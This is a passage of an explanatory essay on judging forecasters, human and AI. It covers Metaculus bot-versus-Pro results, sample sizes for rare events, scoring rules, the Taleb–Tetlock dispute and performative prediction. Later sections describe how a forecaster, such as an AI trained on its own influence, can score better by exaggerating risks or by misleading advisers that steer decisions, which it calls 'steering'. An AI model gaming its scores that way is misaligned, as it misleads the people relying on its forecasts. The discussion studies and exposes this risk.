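Metaculus has compared AI forecasters, which it calls bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters, or Pros, in six seasons. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus ran 62 bots and outside developers ran another 111. The bots competed on 297 questions about events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these questions, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of ten leading bots, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and combined the Pros' forecasts the same way.

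On yes-or-no questions, the head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the two teams' log scores. A bot team's score of −20 means that, on average, the Pros assigned the actual outcome about 1.2 times the probability that the bots did. For a score of −1, the ratio is about 1.01.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
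| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 |

The first five intervals are from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The last one follows from the *p*-value of 0.935 that Wilson reported for the summer. For a gap of 0.26 points, that *p*-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points.

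The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found the Pros ahead (*p* = 0.00001). The score then rose by almost 19 points, about four times the standard error of the change. But the one-point rise between spring and summer 2026 could easily be luck (*p* = 0.784).

The spring interval is also less than half as wide as the one for Q2 2025, although the number of shared questions barely changed, from 93 to 99. A likely reason, based on the sample-size formula, is that luck causes smaller differences between two forecasters' scores when their forecasts are closer together.

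The Pros had the better score on 64% of the spring questions. If each team had an even chance on every question, the probability of a result that lopsided would be about 1 in 200. But counting wins is a poor way to compare forecasters, because it ignores the size of each win. If an event has a 10% chance, someone who says 5% will beat someone who says 10% nine times out of ten, even though 10% is the better forecast. When the event does happen, the person who said 5% loses by a larger margin. Metaculus noted that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros' wins.

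### Failing to find a difference

The Pros' lead in 2026 was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the bots have caught up. A test can miss a real difference when there are too few questions, and Metaculus cautioned against treating the spring result as a tie. In spring, the Pros' lead had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. If their true average lead were 1.25 points, a judge would need about 1,300 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

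To argue that the teams were about equally good, the judge has to say in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Suppose the limit is five points either way. The whole spring interval lies within that limit, so the spring data support that claim. The summer interval extends beyond the limit on both sides because the standard error was larger, so the summer data are weaker evidence of equality even though the gap was smaller.

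Showing that the teams are within one point of each other, a stricter limit, requires far more data. If the teams were equal and the spread of scores were the same as in spring, an 80% chance of showing this would require about 2,800 shared questions. The Forecasting Research Institute faced the same problem when it called parity with superforecasters likely.

### The best of 274 bots

The summer tournament had 274 bots. If they were all equally skilled and their luck was independent, the luckiest would be expected to finish about 2.8 standard errors above the average. In spring, a leading bot's average score on the shared questions had a standard error of about 4 points. With that standard error, the luckiest bot would appear to be about 11 points above the average. If each bot took a test for above-average skill with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 14 would pass by luck.

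Metaculus warned in *Can AI Outpredict Humans*, its report on the first season, that with enough bots, one will do well purely by chance. Wilson reports that only four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in spring, but for that reason this comparison deserves less weight than the one between teams.

The team comparison avoids most of the problem because Metaculus picks the bots for the team by their scores on questions that the Pros did not answer. A bot that was lucky on those questions is no more likely to be lucky on the shared ones. Chosen this way, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros in spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The four-bot team did best, but the differences among the small teams were mostly noise, so calling four the ideal number would be picking a winner after the fact. Adding many weaker bots did lower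 the score, and in the summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Choosing the team this way used about two-thirds of the spring questions, leaving 99 for the comparison with the Pros. The judge could instead test every bot on all the questions and require much stronger evidence from each. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among 274 bots at 5%, the judge can divide 5% by 274 and use a cutoff of about 0.0002 for each bot. This roughly triples the number of questions needed, from about 350 to about 1,100 for an edge of 0.02 in Brier score.

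### Getting more evidence

The simplest remedy is to keep collecting resolved questions. At 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, reaching 1,300 would take more than four years. By then, the bots from the first season would be obsolete, and the judge would know only how a series of different systems had done on average.

Organizers can also encourage each forecaster to answer more questions. Metaculus does this by ranking bots by their total score, since a high average over a few questions may be luck. One bot in spring had an average that would have placed it in the top five, but it had answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. The drawback is that a high rank then partly reflects effort. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that an AI forecaster finished 33rd against 1,130 humans in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament. That put it in the top 3%, but it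 was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

#### Asking everyone the same questions

Paired comparison, in which both forecasters answer the same questions, makes each question more informative. Suppose each event has a 30% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 40%. The first leads by an average of 0.01 per question. If both answer the same questions, the variance of that lead is 0.0084 per question, and a judge needs about 520 questions to tell skill from luck.

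If the two forecasters answer different questions, luck affects each score independently. The variance of the difference between their scores is then the sum of their separate variances, 0.0336 and 0.0084, or 0.042. This is five times the variance when they answer the same questions, so each has to answer about 2,600 questions. The actual number would be higher, because one forecaster might get harder questions than the other.

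Pairing requires both forecasters to be available at the same time. That is easy for two AI systems, but organizers who compare new systems with skilled humans have to recruit the humans again each season. Using humans also limits the number of questions, since ten professionals can't research thousands.

#### Generating questions automatically

AI forecasters have no such limit, so software can write questions for them, as it already does for ForecastBench's dataset questions. Once the software exists, each new question takes very little work, and its answer later comes from the data series it is based on.

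But many of the extra questions come from the same series or from series that move together, so they can provide much less evidence than the same number of independent questions. They also cover only things that someone already measures regularly. A forecaster could do very well on thousands of questions about exchange rates and temperatures without being any good at predicting whether a peace agreement will hold.

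Mistakes in recording outcomes also increase the number of questions needed, especially when software has to read news reports to decide what happened. Suppose each event has a 10% chance of happening, one forecaster says 10%, and another says 20%. With correct records, the first has an edge of 0.01, and a judge needs about 220 questions to detect it. If the software records 5% of outcomes the wrong way round, the events appear to happen 14% of the time. The edge falls to 0.002, and the judge needs about 7,400 questions. If the software made mistakes on more than 6.25% of questions, the worse forecaster would score better in the long run, and adding questions would make the judge more confident in the wrong forecaster.

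#### Comparing across different questions

To compare forecasters who have answered different questions, a judge can use an item-response model, a method from educational testing. ForecastBench's adjustment for dataset questions is similar but simpler, and estimates forecasters' skill and questions' difficulty together. More complex item-response models also estimate how well each question separates skilled forecasters from unskilled ones.

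For example, suppose forecasters A and B answer one set of questions, and A's Brier score is 0.02 better than B's. B and C answer another set, and C's score is 0.01 better than B's. A and C never answered the same question, but the model estimates that A is better than C by 0.01.

This way, forecasters don't all have to answer every question, but luck in either set affects the estimate. If each comparison is equally noisy, the variance is twice that of a direct comparison, so each set needs twice as many questions to be as precise. The estimate also assumes that B was equally good both times and that skill on one set carries over to the other. If B is an AI system that was updated between the two sets, or if A is strong on elections and the second set was about economics, the estimate can be wrong however many questions there are. ForecastBench depends on such links to compare today's AI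 systems with the superforecasters of 2024.

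## What can outcomes show about events that almost never happen?

The sample sizes so far have been for events that happen fairly often. When an event almost never happens, most of the record consists of years without one, and a judge learns very little from each of those years.

Suppose two forecasters, Dora and Emil, estimate the yearly chance of some catastrophe, such as a war that kills more than ten million people. Every year, Dora says 1% and Emil says 0.1%. For simplicity, assume the true chance never changes and the years are independent.

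### A hundred quiet years

Dora gave a year without the catastrophe a probability of 99%, and Emil gave it 99.9%. If the year passes without one, the likelihood ratio of Dora's forecast to Emil's is 0.99/0.999, or 0.991, which favors Emil by less than 1%. After a hundred such years the ratio is about 0.40, which favors him by 2.5 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would then give Emil's a probability of 71%.

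| Catastrophes in 100 years | Evidence favors | Chance if 1% is right | Chance if 0.1% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Emil, 2.5 to 1 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 1 | Dora, 4.1 to 1 | 37.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | Dora, 41 to 1 | 18.5% | 0.4% |
| 3 or more | Dora, over 400 to 1 | 7.9% | less than 0.1% |

A single catastrophe multiplies the ratio by ten in Dora's favor, which cancels the effect of about 254 quiet years. If 1% is right, the logarithm of the ratio grows by 0.0141 a year on average, so its expected value reaches the logarithm of 20 after about 213 years. But Dora needs at least two catastrophes to get to 20 to 1, and there is a 37% chance that fewer than two happen in that time. If 0.1% is right, the expected value takes about 445 years to reach the same threshold in Emil's favor.

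Comparing Brier scores takes longer still. By the sample-size formula for telling skill from luck, a judge needs roughly 3,000 years to have an 80% chance of detecting Dora's edge. If the judge only wants to know whether Emil's 0.1% is too low, 300 years are enough. Two or more catastrophes in that time would count against him, and the chance of seeing that many is 80% if Dora is right and less than 4% if Emil is right. The Brier comparison takes longer mostly because the judge has to show that the true chance is above 0.55%, halfway between the two forecasts. Dora has the better expected score only if it is.

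### The rule of three

Without comparing forecasters, a judge can also use a record with no events to put an upper limit on the true rate. If the chance is *p* each time, the probability of no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which is therefore the upper 95% confidence limit for the chance. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication. For example, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without one can't rule out a complication rate of about 3%.

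A hundred quiet years likewise leave both Dora's and Emil's forecasts well within the limit. Excluding Dora's 1% would take about 300 quiet years, and excluding 0.1% would take about 3,000. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If those 81 years were independent trials with a constant risk, they would exclude a yearly chance above about 3.7%. But the risk has surely varied, and some catastrophes would leave no one to record them.

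### Rare events in an average score

Real benchmarks mix rare events with ordinary questions, and the rare ones have little influence on the Brier score. A forecaster who knows only that an event has probability *b* expects a score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 for a coin flip but 0.0099 for an event with a 1% chance, so even perfect foresight can't improve the expected score on the rare event by more than 0.0099.

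Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 100 questions, half of them coin flips and half about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% on all the coin flips, and scores 0.125 overall (lower is better). Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin flips, for an overall score of about 0.10. The second forecaster therefore ranks higher, although a government worried about disasters would surely prefer the first.

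The disagreement between Dora and Emil barely affects their expected scores. If Dora is right, her expected score is better than Emil's by 0.009², or 0.000081. Over a hundred such risks, her advantage would total 0.0081, which is what a forecaster gains on a single event by correctly giving it a 59% chance instead of 50%.

This follows from how the Brier score weights different uses of a forecast. Suppose someone can pay a cost *c* to avoid a loss of 1, and pays whenever the forecast is above *c*. Averaging this person's losses over all costs from 0 to 1 gives half the Brier score plus an amount that doesn't depend on the forecast. Dora's and Emil's forecasts lead to different decisions only when *c* is between 0.1% and 1%, which is less than a hundredth of the range. But protection against a catastrophe often costs a small fraction of the possible loss, so the costs in that narrow range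 may be the ones that matter.

Calibration can be even less helpful. In another of Paleka and colleagues' examples, a forecaster gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of them does, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest about 0.5%. One of the five wins, which is 20% of that group rather than the predicted 10%, so this forecaster looks worse calibrated despite having given useful information about who was likely to win.

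### One surprise can decide the log score

The log score gives rare events more weight. In the example with 100 questions, perfect foresight gains about 0.20 on each question about a rare event. The improvement on the coin flips gains about 0.22 per question if it comes from well-calibrated forecasts of 82% and 18%, so the two forecasters would finish almost level.

The drawback is that a few surprises can decide the result. Suppose a third forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million every year. A single catastrophe leaves her 9.2 points behind Dora in total log score, and she needs more than 900 quiet years to catch up. A long quiet run can also mislead. Even if Dora is right, there is a 12% chance of 213 quiet years, which would put Emil ahead by almost 7 to 1.

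Mistakes in recording outcomes are especially harmful here, because even a very low error rate can make the worse forecaster win. If the true chance is 0.1% and software gets 1% of outcomes wrong, Dora beats Emil in the long run under either score, although Emil is right. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for one automated method of resolving questions, and show that such errors can reward forecasters for avoiding extreme probabilities. Software is unlikely to misreport a world war, but it could easily misreport a minor border clash or a small company's bankruptcy.

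### Scoring only the disasters

We learn little from quiet years, but scoring forecasters only on the years when a catastrophe happens rewards those who always predict one. Dora's Brier score for those years is 0.98 and Emil's is 0.998, while someone who predicts catastrophe with certainty every year gets a perfect 0.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) and demonstrated it with a simulation. The outcomes had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each was the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast it, another always forecast 0, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to the first forecaster's number.

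| Mean squared error | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always says 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist, a forecaster who always exaggerates, is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. Very high outcomes mostly occur when the random part is large, which nobody could have known in advance, so the exaggerated forecasts come closest.

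Giving disasters extra weight also makes a score improper, even if the judge still scores the years without disasters. If an event's true chance is *q* and the judge counts the forecast's Brier score *w* times whenever the event happens, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting *wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*). With a true chance of 1% and a weight of 99, that is 50%.

People often judge experts by outcomes. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. An appeals court later acquitted them. An earthquake doesn't by itself show that a low forecast probability was unreasonable.

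Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in forecasts of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. Of four statistical models, the one that allowed the economy's behavior and volatility to change over time scored best on GDP growth. But in the tenth of quarters with the worst growth, a simpler model with constant volatility beat it. When the researchers looked only at quarters with high inflation, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

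Just sorting forecasts by outcome introduces a bias, according to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023). In the paper's example, if a supermarket checks its demand forecasts only on days when it runs out of strawberries, the forecasts will seem too low even if they are calibrated. A judge can avoid this bias by grouping cases by forecast, as in an ordinary calibration check, because a forecaster commits to the forecast before the outcome is known.

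### Weighted scores

A judge who cares most about extremes can use a proper weighted score if the forecaster gives a whole distribution for a quantity, such as the number of deaths. For any threshold, the distribution implies a probability that the quantity stays at or below it, and the judge can compute a Brier score for that probability. The continuous ranked probability score adds up these Brier scores over all thresholds. The weighted version gives more weight to high thresholds, or counts only those, but it still includes every case, so it penalizes false alarms when nothing extreme happens.

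In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, this restored the correct ranking of the forecasters. On a scale where lower is better, the informed forecaster scored 0.018, the one who ignored the predictable part scored 0.019, and the extremist scored 0.575.

Weighting removes the incentive to exaggerate, but there are still few disasters to learn from. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones for detecting which of two forecasts was right. One reason is that if one of two fully specified forecasts is correct, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods, which is equivalent to comparing their ordinary log scores.

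Weighted scores can even favor the worse forecast. In one experiment, each sample contained 100 outcomes from a distribution with fairly frequent extremes. One forecast partly allowed for these extremes, and the other was an ordinary bell curve. As the judge raised the threshold, two of the weighted scores increasingly favored the bell curve. When no outcome exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gave extremes the lower probability scores better, just as Emil scores better than Dora after a quiet century even if Dora is right.

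### What expected scores can't reveal about tails

More data would solve that problem for any fixed threshold. But people also want to know about a distribution's tail, meaning how quickly the chance of a loss shrinks as the loss grows. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved a limit that applies to every proper score with finite expected values.

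Let *G* be the true distribution of losses, and let *F* be one with a heavier tail, so that the largest losses are far more likely under *F*. Now take a forecast *M* that mixes a small share *λ* of *F* with *G*. Write S(*M*, *G*) for the expected score of *M* when *G* is true, with lower scores better. The proof has three steps:

1. If *M* were true, *M* would be the best forecast, so S(*M*, *M*) ≤ S(*G*, *M*).
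2. Since *M* is a mixture, each side is a weighted average: (1 − *λ*)S(*M*, *G*) + *λ*S(*M*, *F*) ≤ (1 − *λ*)S(*G*, *G*) + *λ*S(*G*, *F*).
3. If *F* is true, *M* can't do better than *F*, so S(*M*, *F*) is at least S(*F*, *F*). Substituting this and rearranging gives:

S(*M*, *G*) − S(*G*, *G*) ≤ *λ*/(1 − *λ*) × [S(*G*, *F*) − S(*F*, *F*)]

The bracket doesn't depend on *λ*, so as *λ* shrinks, the expected score of *M* approaches that of the true distribution. But *M* has a heavy tail however small *λ* is. When *λ* is one in a million, the two forecasts are almost identical for ordinary losses but completely different for the largest ones. So however close a forecaster's expected score is to that of the true distribution, its tail may not be even roughly right.

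Despite the theorem, a judge can still score forecasts of some less extreme quantities. One is a high quantile, such as the loss exceeded one year in a hundred. Another is the average loss beyond that level, if the forecaster reports the quantile too. But as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, evaluating rare events can take large samples even when a suitable score exists.

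### Taleb and Tetlock

The importance of tails is central to a long dispute between Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters. They began as co-authors, warning in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) that yes-or-no forecasts are a poor guide to real losses, which vary in size.

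In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) describes a trader who predicts that the market will rise but bets that it will fall. The prediction and the bet are consistent if, for example, the market has a 90% chance of rising 1% and a 10% chance of falling 20%, because the average change is then a loss of 1.1%. Someone who always predicted a rise would usually be right but would lose money by acting on it.

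Taleb's best argument is mathematical. If *X* is the size of a loss and *K* is the threshold for calling it a catastrophe, the expected loss from catastrophes is:

*K* × P(*X* > *K*) + ∫ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upward

A yes-or-no forecast covers only the first term. For a bell curve, the second term is small when *K* is far out in the tail. But losses from wars and pandemics are closer to a power law, in which P(*X* > *x*) is proportional to *x*<sup>−*α*</sup>. A smaller *α* means a heavier tail. When *α* is 1.16, the value that matches the rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth, the full expected loss is more than seven times the first term.

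The forecaster with the lower probability may therefore expect more deaths. Suppose Dora thinks *α* is 2 for wars above ten million deaths, and Emil thinks it is 0.5. Even if deaths are capped at a world population of eight billion, Dora's forecast implies about 200,000 deaths a year on average and Emil's about 560,000. The yes-or-no record doesn't test their disagreement about *α*.

During the Covid-19 pandemic the dispute became hostile. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, called superforecasting a "masquerade" when applied to extreme risks. They argued that averages converge far too slowly when tails are heavy. With a tail exponent *α* of about 1.13, estimating an average as reliably as with 30 observations from a bell curve takes about 10¹⁴ observations. Since evidence of a rare disaster comes only after it happens, they recommended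 studying the shape of the tail and taking precautions early.

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that they had never claimed their program measured tails. It was designed to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon, and the question writers chose events they considered 10% to 90% likely. Their strongest argument is that precaution depends on probabilities too. People can imagine almost any technology, from modified crops to a particle collider, ending in catastrophe. A society can't guard against every imagined catastrophe, so it has to decide which are too improbable to act on. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a good forecasting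 record.

Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to fall toward zero as events get rarer, and they say nobody knows how quickly. They describe their opponents as arguing that it may take centuries to learn which forecasters are well calibrated on such events. They reply that debates about these risks depend on probability judgments anyway, so trying to improve those judgments is worthwhile.

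Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that the two programs do not complement each other. They added that a small error in an event's probability can correspond to an enormous error in its size. Under a power law with *α* = 0.5, an event ten times less likely is a hundred times larger. They also doubted that refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any decision.

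Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to disclose how his own strategies for hedging against crashes had performed. Taleb and colleagues answered that qualified investors could see those results, but that a single trading record proves nothing general and can hide the risk of a huge loss. Their point about extreme losses is fair, but it also makes it hard for anyone to demonstrate skill at preparing for them.

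Taleb is right that accurate yes-or-no forecasts don't show how large a catastrophe would be. But the probability still matters, because the expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe times its average size. If both forecasters agreed on the size, a tenfold error in the probability would cause a tenfold error in the expected loss. Forecasters can also forecast size by giving probabilities for several thresholds, such as ten million, a hundred million and a billion deaths. This makes the forecasts more useful but harder to check against outcomes, because fewer catastrophes reach each higher threshold.

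### Pooling many rare events

The 213 cases that Dora needs could be 213 different risks in a single year, such as dam failures, coups, bank collapses and large earthquakes, rather than 213 years of waiting for the same catastrophe. An AI forecaster could easily answer thousands of such questions. If it gives a 1% chance on each of 1,000 independent questions, and 1% is the right probability for each, about ten of the events will happen, with a standard deviation of about three. A judge could then tell that 0.1% would have been much too low, and could probably rule out an average chance of 2.5%. Separating 1% from 1.3% would take many more questions.

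So pooling can show in a year or two whether the events a forecaster gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. It would soon expose a forecaster who says 1% whenever something sounds alarming, or who never goes below 1%.

The events have to be reasonably independent, because even a weak correlation across all the questions limits how much evidence their outcomes provide. Rare disasters often happen together. For example, a financial crisis can cause bank failures, defaults and coups in the same year, while in a quiet year none of them may happen.

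The judge also has to fix the list of questions in advance. Paleka and colleagues point out that questions written afterward from news reports tend to be about things that happened, since newspapers seldom report that a dam held. Such a list brings back the forecaster's dilemma and rewards anyone who predicts trouble.

The most serious limit of pooling is that it checks only whether forecasts are right on average. Suppose a forecaster says 1% on 1,000 questions, but the true chance is 0.1% for half of them and 1.9% for the rest. The expected number of events is still ten, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated while overstating half of the risks tenfold. The judge can look for this by separating the questions into types, such as natural disasters and political crises, but each type then has fewer events. A catastrophe unlike any other is in a group of its own, where another year without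 it still changes the odds between Dora and Emil by less than 1%.

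## What if the forecast changes the outcome, or the outcome is never seen?

With enough time, outcomes would show whether Dora or Emil was right about the yearly chance of a catastrophe, because their forecasts don't affect that chance and somebody is there to record what happens. But people often act on a forecast and prevent the event. They also ask for forecasts about policies that nobody then adopts and disasters that nobody would survive. In these cases, even an endless record can mislead the judge.

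### Heeded warnings

Suppose an AI forecaster gives each of ten dams a 50% chance of failing within a year. The owners read the forecasts and repair all ten dams, and none fails. A gambler who bet against every failure at the forecaster's odds would have turned $1 into $1,024, so the forecaster does very badly on the betting test. Its forecasts may have prevented several floods, but groundless forecasts would have produced the same record.

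In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call predictions performative when they influence what they predict. Such a forecast can make itself come true. In one of their examples, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome changes continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will still be correct after people react to it.

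If people react abruptly to a forecast, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once they have reacted. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50%. In this example, the wave always comes unless they impose distancing, which always prevents it. Any forecast above 50% is therefore too high, and any other forecast is too low. Dawid used the same pattern to make any fixed forecasting rule fail, but here nobody is trying to trick the forecaster.

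### Why exaggeration can pay

Even when a correct forecast exists, it may not get the best score. Suppose that publishing a risk of *p* lowers the true risk to *q* = 0.4 − 0.3*p*. The self-consistent forecast is the one that equals the risk it produces:

*p* = 0.4 − 0.3*p*, so *p* = 0.4/1.3, or about 31%

The expected Brier score is *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*, as before, but *q* now depends on *p*:

expected score = 1.6*p*² − 1.1*p* + 0.4

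The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at *p* = 1.1/3.2, or about 34%. The true risk is then about 30%, so the forecast exaggerates it. This forecast has an expected score of 0.2109, compared with 0.2130 for the self-consistent one.

This happens because the forecast now also affects *q*(1 − *q*), the part of the expected score that comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. A stronger warning pushes the risk further below 50% and makes the event easier to predict. That gain outweighs the small penalty for being wrong.

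When an event is likely, the forecaster has an incentive to understate the risk, because a weaker warning leaves people in more danger and makes the outcome more predictable. For example, if a forecast of *p* makes the true risk 0.9 − 0.3*p*, the best-scoring forecast is about 66%, at which the true risk is about 70%.

A judge who compares Brier scores will prefer the forecaster who exaggerates, and scoring more questions will only make the judge more confident in that choice. A calibration check can expose the exaggeration, because events this forecaster gives a 34% chance happen only 30% of the time, but reliably detecting the gap would take about 590 such forecasts.

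Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied forecasts that can affect their own outcomes in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They call a report honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the report is out. They proved that under every strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest report sometimes scores better, even when exactly one report is honest. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people might respond, the best-scoring report is almost never honest, except possibly at the extremes of the scale.

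For yes-or-no questions, a judge who knows a limit on how much the forecaster can influence the outcome can design a scoring rule that makes the best report almost honest. But the rule then has to reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to honesty.

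Calibration has its own weakness, because several forecasts may be honest. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors react to the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run. A forecaster who always says 90% is perfectly calibrated and has the same expected Brier score as one who always says 10%, but causes far more bank runs. Under their formula, a forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the chance of one about 95%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can pass very demanding calibration tests on outcomes it influences while having the worst possible expected score.

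### Keeping forecasts secret

A defender of outcome-only evaluation can reply that the trouble comes from publishing forecasts, so the judge should score unpublished ones. An AI forecaster could answer a thousand questions, and the judge could keep a random half of the answers secret until the questions resolve, then score only that half. If nobody sees a forecast, exaggerating it can't change the outcome.

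Withholding the forecast works well for most benchmark questions, where one more forecast has little influence. It works less well for serious warnings, because sharing them might save lives. The score also measures only how well the system forecasts what happens when nobody sees its forecasts.

Keeping a forecast secret is also difficult if many people use similar AI systems, since they may get the same forecast from their own systems and act on it. Widespread use of AI forecasters could make later forecasting harder in settings such as financial markets, according to *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report on the investment firm Bridgewater's forecasting system.

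Evaluators could also score only short-range forecasts, which leave people little time to react. Boeken and colleagues report that some Covid forecasters did this. This approach doesn't help with forecasts of events decades away.

The forecasts also depend on how developers train the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster in the first example starts at 40%, 28% of the events happen, and it adopts that frequency as its next forecast. The frequency then rises to 31.6%, and after a few more rounds the forecasts settle at the honest 31%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind lead to honest forecasts, because the forecaster treats the outcomes as given. A system trained to get the best score through its own influence would settle at 34%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first way of getting a good score learning and the second steering.

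### Advice about options nobody chose

The dam forecaster could have given a conditional forecast, such as "50% if nobody repairs it", like the climate projections that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives for different levels of emissions. Boeken and colleagues show that conditioning on people's response makes a correct forecast possible again if the forecast affects the outcome only through that response and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. But once the owners repair the dam, the condition is false and the forecast can't be scored.

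If the forecasts also determine which option people choose, voiding the forecasts for the other options gives forecasters an incentive to mislead. Boeken and colleagues give an example with two options, which could be talks and sanctions to end a war. Talks have a 50% chance of success and sanctions have a 25% chance, and the government chooses whichever has the higher forecast.

| | Honest adviser | Misleading adviser |
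|---|---|---|
| Forecast for talks | 50% | 20% |
| Forecast for sanctions | 25% | 25% |
| Government chooses | talks | sanctions |
| Actual success rate | 50% | 25% |
| Expected Brier score | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The misleading adviser halves the chance of peace but gets the better score, because sanctions are easier to predict. Their forecasts for sanctions are also perfectly calibrated, and the false forecast for talks is never scored. Boeken and colleagues proved that applying an ordinary proper scoring rule to the chosen option can't prevent such manipulation in general.

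The same problem affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. People bet on what would happen under each option, the decision-maker chooses an option based on the prices, and the bets on the other options are void.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B 80%. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she only raises A's forecast to 70%, the manager still hires B, and she earns nothing for what she knows about A. If she also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and she expects to profit from improving A's forecast.

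### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can give experts a strict incentive for honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose the manager will certainly not hire B. Two experts who disagree only about B then expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can give both of them a strict incentive to report honestly.

If every option has some chance of being chosen, the judge can divide the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. The score for an option with a 1% chance, for example, is multiplied by 100 when that option is chosen. The forecaster's expected total is then the same as if people had tried every option, so she can no longer gain by steering the decision toward an option whose outcome is easier to predict.

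Exposing bad advice this way can take a very long time. A judge needs the results of about 70 attempts at talks to show reliably that 20% was a worse forecast than 50%, according to the sample-size formula for telling skill from luck. If the government tries talks only 1% of the time, that takes about 7,000 decisions. The largest possible payment to experts also grows without limit as the chance of choosing an option approaches zero.

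Choosing at random is hardly realistic for grave decisions. A government would have to commit to, say, a 1% chance of starting a war it thinks is a mistake, and then start it if the draw came out that way. Chen and colleagues call such a commitment "simply not credible" even for the manager, who would only risk hiring a slower developer.

When decisions aren't made at random, even accurate conditional forecasts can be bad advice. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that decision markets estimate what happens when people choose an option, which may differ from what the option causes. For example, a board might fire a chief executive only after learning that the company is in trouble. Firings would then tend to coincide with low share prices even if each one helped the company, and a market that correctly predicted this could mislead the board.

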